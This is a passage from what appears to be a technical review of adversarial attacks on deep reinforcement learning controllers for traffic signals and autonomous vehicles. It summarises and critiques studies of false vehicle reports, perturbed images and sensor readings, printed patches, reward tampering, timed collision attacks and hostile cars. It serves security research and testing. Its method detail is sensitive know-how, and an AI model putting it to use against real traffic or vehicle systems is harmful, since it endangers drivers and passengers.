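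False data poses the same problem for ramp meters, the signals that control how quickly cars join a motorway. *Analyzing Robustness of the Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in Ramp Metering Applications* (2023) examines a false-data attack on ramp metering and a defence against it.

### Vehicles that lie

Qu, Tang and Ma's *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems* (2023, first released in 2021) studies an attack by road users. Its DRL signals collect information from nearby vehicles and use it without checking it. A group of colluding vehicles, also trained with DRL, learns to send false information that shortens its own waiting time.

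The attackers don't need the controller's weights, and their false reports are ones a vehicle could really send. They need several cars to cooperate and information about traffic beyond their own approach to the signal. Unlike the attackers in Haydari and colleagues' work, they aim to save time, and any delay to other drivers is a side effect.

In *Reinforcement Learning based Cyberattack Model for Adaptive Traffic Signal Controller*, Irfan, Rahman and colleagues (2022) trained a DQN to add up to two fake vehicles at a time to the approaches of a junction. Only the attacker learns. The signal follows a fixed rule that gives green to the pair of movements with the longest average waiting time, although Saleh and colleagues list this as an attack on "RL-controlled traffic".

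The study is still useful here because it exposes a flaw in how simulators represent fake cars. A fake car exists only as a message, but the simulator puts it on the road, where real cars brake behind it. This creates congestion that a false message could not cause. Irfan and colleagues therefore removed each fake car once it braked harder than about 1 metre per second squared. They also reproduced an earlier attack without this correction. It looked more damaging, which they attribute partly to real cars getting stuck behind fake ones.

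Second, the effect of a false report depends on the controller. Fake cars that disappear when they brake add to the number of vehicles on an approach but add little to its total waiting time, so they lower the average wait and should make the rule give that approach less green. At the Cologne junction, fake cars get their approach more green. An attacker who knows nothing about a controller may therefore not know whether fake cars will increase or reduce an approach's green time. Irfan and colleagues suggest testing their attack on a DRL signal but did not do so.

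*A semi-black-box approach for falsified trajectory injection attack against network signal control* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, uses a surrogate model to design false vehicle trajectories and injects them across a road network. It is less clear whether the controller under attack uses DRL, so the study cannot safely be counted as a test of DRL. Saleh and colleagues place it among attacks on DRL signals, but they also place Irfan and colleagues there, and the title refers only to "network signal control".

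*Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception* (Li, Zhu and Feng, 2025) tested attacks on a traffic signal that uses cooperative perception, in which automated cars report their own positions and the other vehicles their sensors detect. One fake car can therefore report a whole group of fake vehicles, and the attacker does not have to give each of them an identity.

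The target controller receives the number of vehicles and their speed differences on each road segment, the current signal phase, and how long that phase has lasted. It then keeps the phase or moves to the next one. Its reward penalises delay and phase changes, so the controller is a reinforcement learner, although the poster on the work calls it only "learning-based" and does not name the algorithm.

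The attacker, a version of PPO, simultaneously chooses which approach to target and how many fake vehicles to add to each segment. Its reward rises with total delay and falls with each fake vehicle. It doesn't need the controller's weights, but it receives the same traffic data as the controller, which is a lot for an outsider to know. Average delay rose by 62.5 per cent. The percentage increase at Cologne was much larger, but the two figures aren't comparable because the attackers had different limits and the studies measured different things.

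### A false queue on one approach in Cologne

Saleh and colleagues used a junction from a public benchmark, with its real road layout and calibrated traffic. The signal controls two lanes on each of the four approaches. Every ten seconds, a PPO controller picks one of eight phases. If the phase changes, the first three of the next ten seconds are yellow.

The 16 inputs are the queue length and the waiting time of the first vehicle in each of the eight lanes. A value of 1 stands for 40 vehicles or 200 seconds. The reward is the improvement since the last decision:

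r = (W_before − W_now)/200 + (L_before − L_now)/40

W is the total of the eight waiting times and L is the total queue length. This reward gives the controller an incentive to serve long queues, but the controller's inputs don't distinguish real queues from false ones.

The attacker uses a vehicle or transmitter on one approach. She knows the queue lengths and waiting times there, which are four of the 16 inputs, and can see the current signal phase. She can change only the two queue lengths, and can only increase them. She can add up to ten fake vehicles to each of the two lanes when ε = 0.25, and up to twenty when ε = 0.5.

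The attack depends heavily on the assumption that the attacker controls the combined figures for her whole approach. Saleh and colleagues have in mind either a device that reports for the whole approach or one that sends messages under several identities. They do not claim that one authenticated car could pass as ten. The fake car described by Li, Zhu and Feng would be another way to control the figures, if the signal accepted reports about other vehicles.

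The attacker first records the four inputs and the resulting phases during two simulated periods of normal traffic, then trains a surrogate to predict the phase. The surrogate was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for one that received all 16 inputs. At each decision, she runs ten steps of PGD to find false queues that raise the same loss as in the delivery van example, which makes the surrogate less likely to pick the phase it would choose for the true report. An attacker who wants a green light can instead raise the logarithm of the combined probability of all phases that serve her approach.

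The table gives the average wait in seconds over eight simulation runs. Without an attack it was 5.3 seconds.

| How the attacker chooses the false queues | Up to 10 fake vehicles per lane | Up to 20 fake vehicles per lane |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, surrogate with 4 inputs | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| PGD, surrogate with all 16 inputs | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| JSMA, surrogate with 4 inputs | 15.2 | 27.7 |
| Near-ties only | 5.2 | 5.3 |
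| Always report the largest allowed queue | 17.5 | 28.4 |
| Add a random number of vehicles | 9.8 | 16.2 |

The attack did about as much damage with the poor surrogate as with the good one. A statistical test did not confirm that the two effects were equivalent to within two seconds, but hiding the other approaches from the attacker clearly did not protect the controller.

Always reporting the largest allowed queue caused slightly more delay than using a surrogate, and it required no model, gradient or record of the signal's behaviour. An attacker who can only exaggerate the number of cars has little to calculate. A surrogate still lets the attacker choose between causing delay and getting a green light for herself, and the surrogate attack did not interfere with about a quarter of the decisions.

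Random inflation nearly doubled the average wait at the lower limit and tripled it at the higher one, so Saleh and colleagues' claim that it fails seems too strong. It may do less damage than constant inflation only because it adds fewer vehicles on average. If the random numbers are spread evenly between zero and the limit, they average half the limit, and random inflation of up to twenty vehicles led to about the same average wait (16.2 seconds) as constant inflation by ten (17.5 seconds).

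### Knowledge of the controller against freedom to alter its inputs

A separate comparison, with ten simulation runs and a limit of ten vehicles per lane, measured how much an attacker gains from having the controller's weights. The average wait was 5.2 seconds without an attack and 16.4 seconds under the surrogate attack. A white-box attacker, who had the real gradients but could still only inflate the same two queues, raised it to 17.0 seconds. The difference between the two attacks was not statistically significant.

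A second white-box attacker could change all 16 inputs in either direction. With the same ε, this attacker could hide ten real cars on another road or take 50 seconds off a reported waiting time. The average wait rose to 56.4 seconds.

So the extra damage came almost entirely from being able to alter more inputs, rather than from knowing the weights. FGSM attacks on a signal, like those on the van's seven readings, normally assume that the attacker can change everything the controller receives. The damage reported in earlier white-box tests may therefore reflect that broad access more than the danger of leaked weights, and it probably overstates what a single car sending false reports could do.

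They may still be about right for someone who controls the whole feed from the detectors. The 56.4-second attack, which Saleh and colleagues call non-realizable, is so only for an attacker who is confined to one approach and can only add vehicles. The comparison also gives the attacker access to the other approaches and the waiting times, and allows negative changes, all at once. Because it does not separate the effects of these additions, a designer can't tell from it which inputs most need protection.

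The white-box attacker only tried to push the controller off its preferred phase at each decision, without considering which wrong phase would cause the longest delay or what would happen afterwards. This further weakens the claim that access to the weights "buys almost nothing". In the home battery test, an attacker that had learned which actions were harmful did far more harm. An attacker with the real weights who planned several decisions ahead might well beat 17.0 seconds, even with only two queues to inflate. With whole vehicles and a limit of ten per lane, there are only 121 possible false reports at each decision, so such an attacker could test them all in a simulator.

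### Who waits, and how general the result is

Drivers on the other three approaches bear almost all of the delay. With ten fake vehicles per lane, their average wait rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, while the wait on the attacker's approach fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds. That approach had a green light 46 per cent of the time before the attack, 66 per cent with ten fake vehicles per lane, and 72 per cent with twenty.

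The signal also changed phase less often than before, so it lost less time to yellow lights. The delay therefore comes from giving one road too much green time, not from frequent switching.

A driver who lies gains only half a second, so at a junction where queues are already short, the attack makes more sense as sabotage than as a way to shorten a trip. The gain could be larger where waits are long, as Qu, Tang and Ma assume, but Saleh and colleagues did not test a congested junction. They did test traffic that was 20 per cent lighter and 20 per cent heavier. Twenty fake vehicles per lane raised the wait from 2.9 to 20.9 seconds in the lighter traffic and from 8.3 to 26.3 seconds in the heavier traffic.

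Even under the worst of the realizable attacks, the controller did better than a fixed-time plan, whose average wait was 38.9 seconds. But the fixed-time plan may have been a poor one, so this doesn't prove that an attacked DRL signal is still worth having. The Cologne controller cut the average wait by 86 per cent compared with that plan, while the Kuwaiti controller cut delay by 46 per cent compared with fixed timing, although the two studies use different measures.

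Saleh and colleagues did not test any defences. They suggest checking reports against physical limits, such as how quickly a queue can grow, and comparing reports from different approaches to the junction. A growth limit would catch a sudden jump of ten cars, but it would not detect the false count once it stayed constant, and an attacker could avoid the limit by adding the cars one by one. It may be easier to check whether the queue ever empties. If a lane has had a green light for half a minute and at least ten cars are still reported as halted, either something is blocking the lane or the cars don't exist.

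All of these results come from one junction, so they do not show whether a false queue would also disturb neighbouring signals. The preprint is also inconsistent about how many controllers were tested. Its results section describes repeating the attack on five separately trained PPO controllers. With ten fake vehicles per lane, the average wait across the five rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, with individual results between 10.0 and 13.3 seconds. However, the limitations section states that all results come from a single trained controller and leaves tests on others for future work.

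Saleh and colleagues describe the controller they studied in detail as "among the more susceptible", but its 15.4 seconds is higher than the result for any of the five. If the repeat took place as described, 11.9 seconds is the better estimate of the effect of ten fake vehicles per lane at this junction. Otherwise, the finding is based on one network, and nobody knows how typical it is.

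## Altered camera images and sensor readings in driving

False data that would only delay traffic at a signal can cause a crash when given to a self-driving car, because the car may not have time to correct its mistake after pulling out in front of another.

Some learned driving policies steer directly from camera images, which contain thousands of pixels. Others choose a lane or an acceleration from a state vector that lists the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. An attacker can attack an image-based policy digitally, by altering the image between the camera and the network, or physically, by placing something in the camera's view. The experiments on state vectors assume that the attacker can already alter data inside the car.

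### Digital changes to the image

Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a DQN that drives in the simulator TORCS using images of 84 by 84 pixels. Estimating the gradient by finite differences, as in the delivery van study, takes thousands of queries for each image. Pan and colleagues reduced the number by first probing a random sample of pixels. Where the gradient was large, they probed the neighbouring pixels, then the neighbours of those, and so on. This saves queries if the influential pixels lie close together, which the team expected because many networks process images patch by patch.

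The attack pushes the DQN towards the action with the lowest Q-value. The table gives the total reward over the first 500 frames with ε = 0.05.

| Attack | Queries per image | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 571.4 |
| FGSM with the victim's weights | – | 5.8 |
| FGSM computed on a surrogate | – | 45.2 |
| Finite differences on every pixel | 14,112 | 11.9 |
| Pixel sampling, 40 rounds | about 3,500 | 43.2 |
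| Pixel sampling, 10 rounds | about 1,200 | 220.6 |

Secret weights therefore gave this driver little protection, although the reward does not show whether the car crashed, left the road or just stopped.

An attack that needs thousands of queries per image is too slow to use on a moving car. Pan and colleagues therefore computed a single perturbation from the first ten frames and added it unchanged to every later frame. The reward fell to 9.4, slightly lower than when they estimated a new perturbation for each frame. A fixed pattern of random noise did not lower the reward.

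The attacker still needs about 141,000 queries for those ten frames, but someone with a copy of the driving software could run the queries in advance. With ε = 0.05, each pixel changes by up to 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. Such a change would survive 8-bit encoding, unlike the smallest changes Huang and colleagues used on Atari games.

A universal perturbation is one that does not depend on the current image. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tested universal perturbations on three Atari games. They point out that earlier attacks were either too slow or had to rewrite images already stored in the agent's memory. Their attack is fast enough to run between the frames of a 60 Hz camera, which arrive about 17 milliseconds apart. They also built a detector and report that it catches every perturbation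 against DRL policies known at the time, including their own.

### Altered images and rewards during training

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Navigation on Duckietown Platform*, Hosseini, Houti and Qadir (2023) attacked a PPO controller while it was learning to follow a lane from images. The experiments took place in the simulator for Duckietown, an educational robotics platform with miniature cars and roads.

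The first attack altered the images digitally. According to Duckietown's summary of the study, very small perturbations made the car drive in circles. The second attack tampered with the reward, and the car drove the wrong way down the road.

If the attacker rewards progress in the wrong direction, for example, PPO reinforces the actions that move the car that way. Checking the camera images after training would not reveal the problem, because the images are genuine and the fault is in the policy.

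Both attacks produced a car that drives badly all the time. Anyone who tested the car before putting it on the road would notice, so an attacker would probably prefer a backdoor. Hosseini and colleagues left testing on a real miniature car to later work.

### Attacks on an object detector

*Real-time Adversarial Image Perturbations for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also alters a digital image stream and includes a demonstration on a robot. However, it uses reinforcement learning to carry out the attack, which exploits a weakness in object detection.

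Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris (2022) describe a similar attack in more detail in *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles*. Malware alters the camera image so that the detector locates its target in the wrong place, and the guidance software steers towards that place. A learned policy chooses where the false target should appear, and a second network produces the altered image in a single pass. The malware attacks only when it predicts that the deception will work better than average. Yoon and colleagues tested the attack on a small indoor drone.

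In that system, conventional software turns the detected position into steering commands. The experiments therefore give little evidence of how a DRL driver would react to an altered image.

The DRL drivers in TORCS and Duckietown learned a single driving task in a simulator. Results for them may not apply to recent driving models that combine camera images with language, even those trained partly with reinforcement learning.

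### Patterns placed in the scene

An attacker without access to a car's electronics can still place an object beside the road. *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tests this in CarRacing, a simple driving simulator, by placing a patterned rectangle beside the track. The attacked actor-critic policy takes greyscale overhead images of the track as input and controls steering, acceleration and braking.

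The pattern stays fixed to the ground while the car moves past it. One picture must therefore keep working as its position and angle in the car's view change. The attacker also wants the car to end up in a particular place, such as off the road, and looks for the pattern Δ that minimises

Σₜ ‖oₜ − o_target‖², with no pixel of Δ larger than ε

Here oₜ is the view at step t without the pattern, o_target is the view the attacker wants the car to reach, and the sum runs over 25 steps.

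To calculate the gradient, the attacker has to trace how the pattern changes the first action, how that action changes the next view, and so on. The attacker can use the victim's weights to calculate its response to each view, but not how its actions change the next view, so Buddareddygari and colleagues trained a model to predict the next view from the current view and action. They added noise to the car's actions when collecting the training data, because a car that always drives well would record no views from the grass.

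The pattern lowered the reward over the 25 steps by 18 per cent on the straight and by 32 per cent on both the left and right bends. Random patterns lowered it by 11 per cent on the right bend and had no effect on the straight or the left bend. On the straight, the car ended up partly off the road, although the target view showed it completely off.

The attack needed strong contrast. The figures above are for ε = 0.9, which allows almost any shade of grey. With ε = 0.1 on the straight, the pattern changed the car's actions no more than a random one did. The location also mattered, and the attack weakened when the rectangle was partly out of view. Extending the attack from 25 to 30 steps made it harder to reach the target, because the car had passed the pattern by then.

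Buddareddygari and colleagues suggest that a hacker could use a billboard in the same way. But a billboard stands upright, so their simulator's top-down view would show little more than its edge. They compare that view to simplified LiDAR data. Real LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses, so a flat printed pattern would probably affect it much less than it affects a grey image. The experiment therefore does not test a LiDAR-based driver, and none of the other DRL drivers in this section used raw LiDAR or radar data.

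Pan and colleagues tested printed patterns on a physical robot, the Anki Vector toy. A DQN used the robot's camera to choose between going forward, turning left and turning right inside a closed playground. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, cameras shift colours, and nobody mounts a pattern exactly where planned, so the researchers optimised each pattern over many random crops, rotations and changes of brightness and contrast at once.

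They tried each patch from 50 viewing angles. Directly in front of the robot, the patch computed from the DQN's weights succeeded 55 per cent of the time, and the patch computed using only queries succeeded 50 per cent of the time. When the patches were slightly off to one side, above or below, success fell to between 29 and 48 per cent. They did not compare either patch with a random print, so some of the errors may have come from the robot seeing an unfamiliar object. Still, the experiment shows that an attack can work with a printed patch and a real camera, which none of the purely digital tests can show.

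Pan and colleagues also changed the simulated road. In TORCS, the attacker could alter friction and the size of bumps by up to 10 per cent to bring the car into a chosen bad state. A DRL search for harmful settings got only slightly closer to that state than a random search (a distance of 22.75 against 25.02). They nevertheless consider changes to the environment a more realistic risk than false images, because the attacker doesn't need access to the car's software.

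### False positions and speeds on a motorway

In *Zeroth-Order Optimization Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Changing Algorithms*, Zhang, Azad and colleagues (2023) attacked two driving agents in highway-env, a lightweight motorway simulator, with fewer than 30 cars on the road. Each agent receives a state vector containing its own car's position and velocity and the relative positions and velocities of the other cars. One agent is a DQN that can change lane left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The other uses DDPG to set the acceleration and steering angle directly. Both gain reward for driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, and lose reward in a collision.

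The delivery van attack estimated the gradient by changing one input at a time. Here the attacker changes all the inputs at once in a random direction, records how the result changes, and repeats this for several directions:

g ≈ Σₖ (d/μ) × [f(x + μuₖ) − f(x)] × uₖ

In this formula x is the observation, d the number of inputs, uₖ a random direction of length 1 and μ a small step. The attacker wants to lower f. The formula adds directions in which f rises to g and subtracts those in which f falls. With enough directions, g points roughly the same way as the true gradient.

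The attacker then moves every input by a fixed amount against the sign of g, much as in FGSM.

Zhang and colleagues ran up to 100 rounds of this for every driving decision. With ten random directions, for example, each round takes 11 queries, so 100 rounds take 1,100. Most of the successful attacks needed no more than 50 rounds. The method is called ZO-SignSGD, where "ZO" (zeroth-order) means that it uses the values of f but not its derivatives.

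The function f is the sum of the size of the changes to the readings and the distance between the agent's action and the one the attacker wants. The attacker tries to keep both small, so the changes can shrink again once the agent's action matches the desired one. For the DQN, the desired action was to accelerate, which keeps the car from changing lane. For DDPG, it was full throttle with a turn to the right.

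Over 100 episodes, the attack cut the mean reward by 65 per cent for the DQN (from 310.6 to 108.2) and by 80 per cent for DDPG (from 232.8 to 45.4). Zhang and colleagues show a picture of a crash but do not report how often the cars crashed. They also do not compare the attack with random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the careful choice of false readings.

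DDPG may be more vulnerable than the DQN to query attacks because its output is the action itself. An attacker who can feed it false readings and watch the throttle and steering can calculate f. For the DQN, the attacker also needs the Q-values, as in the van study.

The false readings may also have been larger than the paper's stated limit suggests. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker can change a sensor value by up to 10 per cent, and they adjusted the attack to keep the distortion within 0.2, which they treat as the same limit. But on an input scaled from −1 to 1, 0.2 is 10 per cent of the whole range, not of the true value. The simulator scales positions from a range of −100 to 100, presumably in metres. If the limit applies to each input, another car could appear 20 metres from its true position, so a car just ahead could seem to be just behind.

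The van study and Pan and colleagues had already estimated gradients from queries, although this study claims to be the first to use zeroth-order attacks on DRL. Retraining on false readings hardly helped either driver and more than halved the reward each earned in normal driving.

### Choosing the moment

Zhang and colleagues attacked at every step, which is unnecessary if only a few decisions matter. A car on an empty road can usually brake a little too early or too late without harm, but the same mistake in front of oncoming traffic may be fatal. Each action also changes what the driver sees next, so the attacker cannot judge each moment separately. A 30-step episode has more than a billion possible combinations of steps to attack.

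In Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the attacker uses the victim's own preferences to choose the moment. For a policy that gives each action a probability π, the test is

c(s) = highest π(a | s) − lowest π(a | s)

The attacker acts only when c reaches a threshold β, using a Carlini–Wagner attack to push the victim towards its least preferred action. In Pong, c is small while the ball is far away, because moving up or down makes little difference, and large when the ball is about to reach the paddle and one direction is clearly better. For a DQN, c is calculated from softmax probabilities instead of π.

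Lin and colleagues tested this on five Atari games with agents trained by DQN and A3C. On average, attacking a quarter of the steps reduced the agents' reward as much as attacking all of them. Their rule is almost the opposite of the near-tie rule that failed at the Cologne junction, though changing a strong preference may need a larger perturbation.

This test has drawbacks for driving. The attacker has to find a suitable β for each task, and a driving agent that sets its acceleration on a continuous scale has no short list of actions to compare. The gap in preferences also reflects the victim's whole reward, which may include speed or comfort as well as the risk of a crash.

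Lin and colleagues also tested an "enchanting attack", which aims to lead the agent into a particular state. A model predicts the future images that would follow from a series of actions. The attacker samples 2,000 series, keeps the 400 that end closest to the target state and searches again around those. It then alters the current image so that the agent takes the first action of the best series, and plans again from the state the agent reaches.

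In three of the five games, the attack reached targets up to 40 steps ahead more than 70 per cent of the time. It worked less well in the other two, where several enemies move at random and the predictions were less accurate. Lin and colleagues suggest that such an attack could make a self-driving car hit an obstacle. They did not test it in driving, where other road users would probably also make prediction harder.

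### A learned attack on a left turn

In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) applied timed attacks to driving and let the attacker learn when to attack. In the simulator SUMO, a car has to turn left across traffic at a junction without signals. It receives its own speed and direction, plus the distance, bearing, speed and direction of the six nearest vehicles within 200 metres. It can only accelerate or brake. They tested four driving agents, trained with PPO, SAC, TD3 (an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions, like DDPG) and FNI-RL, a method designed for safe driving.

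The attacker is a separate PPO policy. At each step, it receives the car's observation, the action the car is about to take and the number of attacks it has left. It outputs whether to attack now and a target acceleration for the car. If it attacks, FGSM or PGD alters the observation to push the car towards that acceleration.

The attacker earns a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The driver also earns reward for speed, so an attacker trained on the opposite of the driver's reward might have learned just to slow the car down. During training, an episode ends as soon as the attacker has used up its attacks, which keeps the training data from filling up with steps at which the attacker can't act.

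The table gives the share of 100 test episodes that ended in a collision. The attacks use FGSM. In the "random" column, the attacker picks a random acceleration at each step and alters the readings to make the agent choose it.

| Driver | No attack | Random | Learned, every step | Learned and timed | Attacks per episode when timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 46% | 98% | 96% | 2.5 |
| SAC | 0% | 47% | 94% | 88% | 2.7 |
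| TD3 | 20% | 76% | 100% | 94% | 2.0 |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 49% | 100% | 94% | 2.8 |

With PGD, the timed attack caused collisions in 89 to 98 per cent of episodes and needed 2.1 to 3.4 attacks. Attacking at every step took about 17 to 23 attacks, depending on the driver and method. Timing therefore achieved nearly the same harm with far fewer false readings, but did not generally increase the harm. As a best case for the attacker, Fan and colleagues replaced the car's chosen acceleration outright, which raised the collision rate only to between 94 and 100 per cent.

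Timing the attack probably helps more here than with the home battery because the danger lasts only a few seconds and a crash cannot be undone. The timed attack also depends on there being other cars to hit. In lighter traffic, it caused collisions in 64 to 84 per cent of episodes.

Some of the drivers crashed often even without an attack. TD3 crashed in a fifth of the normal episodes, and the PPO driver crashed in almost a third of those with lighter traffic. The result for FNI-RL is more worrying, because without an attack it crashed in at most 2 per cent of episodes at any traffic level.

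Fan and colleagues also report that timing improved "attack efficiency" by more than 130 per cent. They define this measure themselves:

attack efficiency = collision rate × e^(−0.05 × number of attacks)

Cutting the number of attacks from 17 to 3 doubles this score even if the collision rate stays the same, so the improvement mostly reflects fewer attacks and does not mean that more cars crashed.

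Fan and colleagues call their attack black-box because the attacker does not know the driving agent's weights or gradients. But FGSM and PGD need gradients, and the paper describes neither a surrogate model nor a method for estimating gradients from queries. Until someone shows where the gradients come from, it is safer to treat this as a white-box result. The paper also gives no value for ε, so readers can't tell whether the false readings moved other cars by centimetres or by many metres.

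They describe the attack as stealthy because it alters readings only rarely and keeps each change within a limit, but they did not test it against a detector. A detector that keeps a running total, like the one Haydari and colleagues used at traffic signals, would have only two or three false readings to add up before the crash. A check for sudden jumps between readings might catch the first false one, but the car would have to respond to the warning before acting on that reading.

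## Hostile road users and altered control commands

Checks on sensor readings can't detect attacks that leave the readings true. An attacker can still cause a crash this way by driving another car in a way that provokes a mistake, or by changing the steering command after the policy issues it.

### Opponents that exploit what the victim sees

Another driver can't add noise to a camera image or make a building disappear. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave and colleagues used simulated robots to test whether an attacker that can only move its own body can still mislead a DRL policy. They call such an attacker an adversarial policy.

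The next state depends on what both players do:

next state ~ T(state, attacker's action, victim's action)

Because the victim has finished learning, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment and train by ordinary reinforcement learning, for which Gleave and colleagues used PPO. The attacker had no access to the victim's weights, but it trained against the victim for 20 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues consider a fixed victim realistic because engineers usually validate a safety-critical system and then freeze it.

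In one game, the victim has to run past a blocker to a finish line. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of the time, and one controlled by the adversarial policy won 86 per cent. The adversarial blocker never stood up, but lay on the ground in odd positions that made the victim fall over.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the attacker's position from the runner and showed it a typical starting position instead. The blinded runner beat the attacker 99 per cent of the time, although it did worse than before against a normal blocker. So the runner had lost because of what it saw, not because it was physically blocked. Strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner, since opponents that moved randomly or lay still won less than 1 per cent of these games.

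Gleave and colleagues found that human-shaped victims were much more vulnerable than four-legged robots, which have fewer joints to observe. A driving policy that receives only a few numbers about each nearby car may therefore give an attacker less to exploit than one that uses camera images. They tested only games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They note that in driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable because it relies on other road users to cooperate.

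### Cars that learn to cause crashes

Behzadan and Munir (2019), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a hostile car in the simulator TORCS. A DDPG attacker drove one car, the driver under test drove another, and three ordinary bots shared the road. At each step the attacker received

r = 200 (if the two cars collide) − distance between them

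One of the two tested drivers uses a DRL policy. The other, a bot called Olethros, uses model-predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead with a model of how the car moves. The results are averages over 100 runs.

| Measure | DRL driver | Model-predictive driver |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes the attacker needed | 890 | 470 |
| Time to collision | 51.31 s | 22.44 s |
| Attacker's best return | 15,400 | 13,900 |
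| Damage | 46.4% | 44.7% |

The DRL driver survived more than twice as long, and the attacker needed nearly twice as many episodes to learn to hit it. Behzadan and Munir conclude that the DRL driver is more resilient but "less robust" because the attacker's return was higher.

The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. Under the stated formula, only steps in collision can earn a positive reward, and each earns at most 200. A return of 13,900 therefore requires at least 70 such steps, so it may mostly reflect how long the cars stayed in contact. The damage figures are also hard to use because the paper does not specify which car they refer to.

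The experiment tested only one driver of each type, so it can't show that DRL generally copes better than model-predictive control. It also didn't compare the trained attacker with an untrained car that simply drives at the victim, so the benefit of training is unknown.

Behzadan and Munir describe two other goals for a hostile car but did not test them. It could make the victim hit a third vehicle, or use the victim's evasive manoeuvres to push it off its route. A real attacker might prefer either, since their own car could stay undamaged.

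In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) use a reward that discourages the attacker from crashing its own car. The attacker receives 1 if only the victim crashes, 0.5 if both cars crash, and −1 if only the attacker crashes. The victim is a PPO driving agent in highway-env that learned to drive among cars following fixed rules. Its inputs and five possible actions are similar to those of the lane-changing DQN that Zhang and colleagues attacked.

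The PPO driver earned less reward once TD3 attackers replaced the rule-following cars, but Srinivasan and colleagues don't report how often it crashed. The driver also earns reward for speed and for keeping to the right-hand lane, so some of the loss could come from hostile cars blocking its way.

### An attack or a stress test

Engineers use the same method to look for faults before a car goes on the road. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (2022) describes this testing as "attacking" the car, which it calls the "victim". But a tester wants to find crashes that a better driver would have avoided, whereas an attacker may be content with any crash. If a car swerves from one metre away, it will hit the car beside it however well that car is driven, so a tester learns nothing about that car's policy from the crash.

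*FREA* (2024), a method for generating test scenarios, draws the line with the "largest feasible region", the set of states from which some driving policy could still avoid a collision. Its hostile cars learn to create danger while leaving the tested car inside that region. *SaFeR* (2026) uses the same region and defines a violation h, which is −1 while the cars are more than a set distance apart and a large positive number M once they are not. The value of a state is then

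V(s) = min over driving policies of [max over all future steps of h]

If V is −1, at least one way of driving keeps the cars apart from then on. If it is M, none does.

That minimum is hard to calculate. *SaFeR* points out that the tested car usually follows one fixed policy, so its recorded drives cover only part of the region. A tester who relied on records from a poor policy would classify some avoidable crashes as unavoidable and so excuse the policy's own mistakes.

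*Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which generates scenarios with language models, uses a simpler rule. A collision counts as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had 5 metres of space to one side or enough clear road ahead to stop:

stopping distance = v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres

At 20 metres per second, that is about 32 metres. The rule leaves out reaction time, and it can count a crash as the driver's fault even when the driver had no reason to brake. For example, if a hostile car cuts in one second before the impact, the crash counts as avoidable because the road ahead was clear two seconds before the impact. *Teach-to-Crash* treats the result as only "weak evidence" of a fault that engineers could correct.

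Another approach makes the hostile car drive like a person. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) sorts collisions by the cars' relative position, speed and steering, and reports that its method produced none of the counter-intuitive types, such as rear-to-rear crashes. Human-like driving makes the tests more realistic, but people also cause crashes that the other driver can't avoid.

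Neither of the hostile-car studies with DRL victims separates avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. Behzadan and Munir look for "inevitable collision states", from which every possible manoeuvre ends in a crash. Srinivasan and colleagues say their collision penalty applies when the car could have slowed down or changed lane, but their formula subtracts 1 for every collision. Both studies could have replayed each crash with a different driver in the victim's place, much as Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner with a blinded one.

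Unavoidable crashes still matter to the people in the car. But an attacker doesn't need DRL to ram a car, and replacing the victim's DRL policy with another driver would not protect the passengers.

### Changing the command after the decision

An attacker can also change a command on its way from the policy to the motors. *ASGARD* (2026) describes an attack on drones flown by reinforcement learning, in which the attacker overwrites the command while it is briefly in memory, before the motors read it. The policy and any check on its inputs still appear normal. In a car, an attacker could also forge messages on the CAN bus, the internal network that carries commands, or disturb the signal to the steering motor with electromagnetic interference.

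The survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues credits Lee and colleagues with the first attacks of this kind on DRL. Lee and colleagues designed a "myopic" attack for the current step alone and a "look-ahead" attack planned over several steps. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*, applied this kind of attack to two kinds of autonomous driver in the CARLA simulator.

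The end-to-end driver is a single SAC policy that turns camera images directly into steering and acceleration. The modular driver, CARLA's autopilot, plans a path and follows it with a PID controller, which corrects the steering based on the size, duration and rate of change of the error. Each drives at 16 metres per second and has 18 seconds to overtake six cars travelling at 6 metres per second. Without an attack, neither crashed during testing.

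The attacker changes only the steering, so the victim can still brake. In the follow-up, Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, give the numbers for the steering command:

steerₜ = 0.1 × (uₜ + δₜ) + 0.9 × steerₜ₋₁, with |δₜ| ≤ ε

Here uₜ is the driver's adjustment, between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and δₜ is the attacker's addition. With a budget of ε = 1, the attacker can shift the steering by 10 per cent of its maximum in one 0.1-second step. If it pushes the same way for a full second and the driver doesn't respond, the shift grows to 65 per cent. A driver that responded at once could cancel the attack by steering fully the other way.

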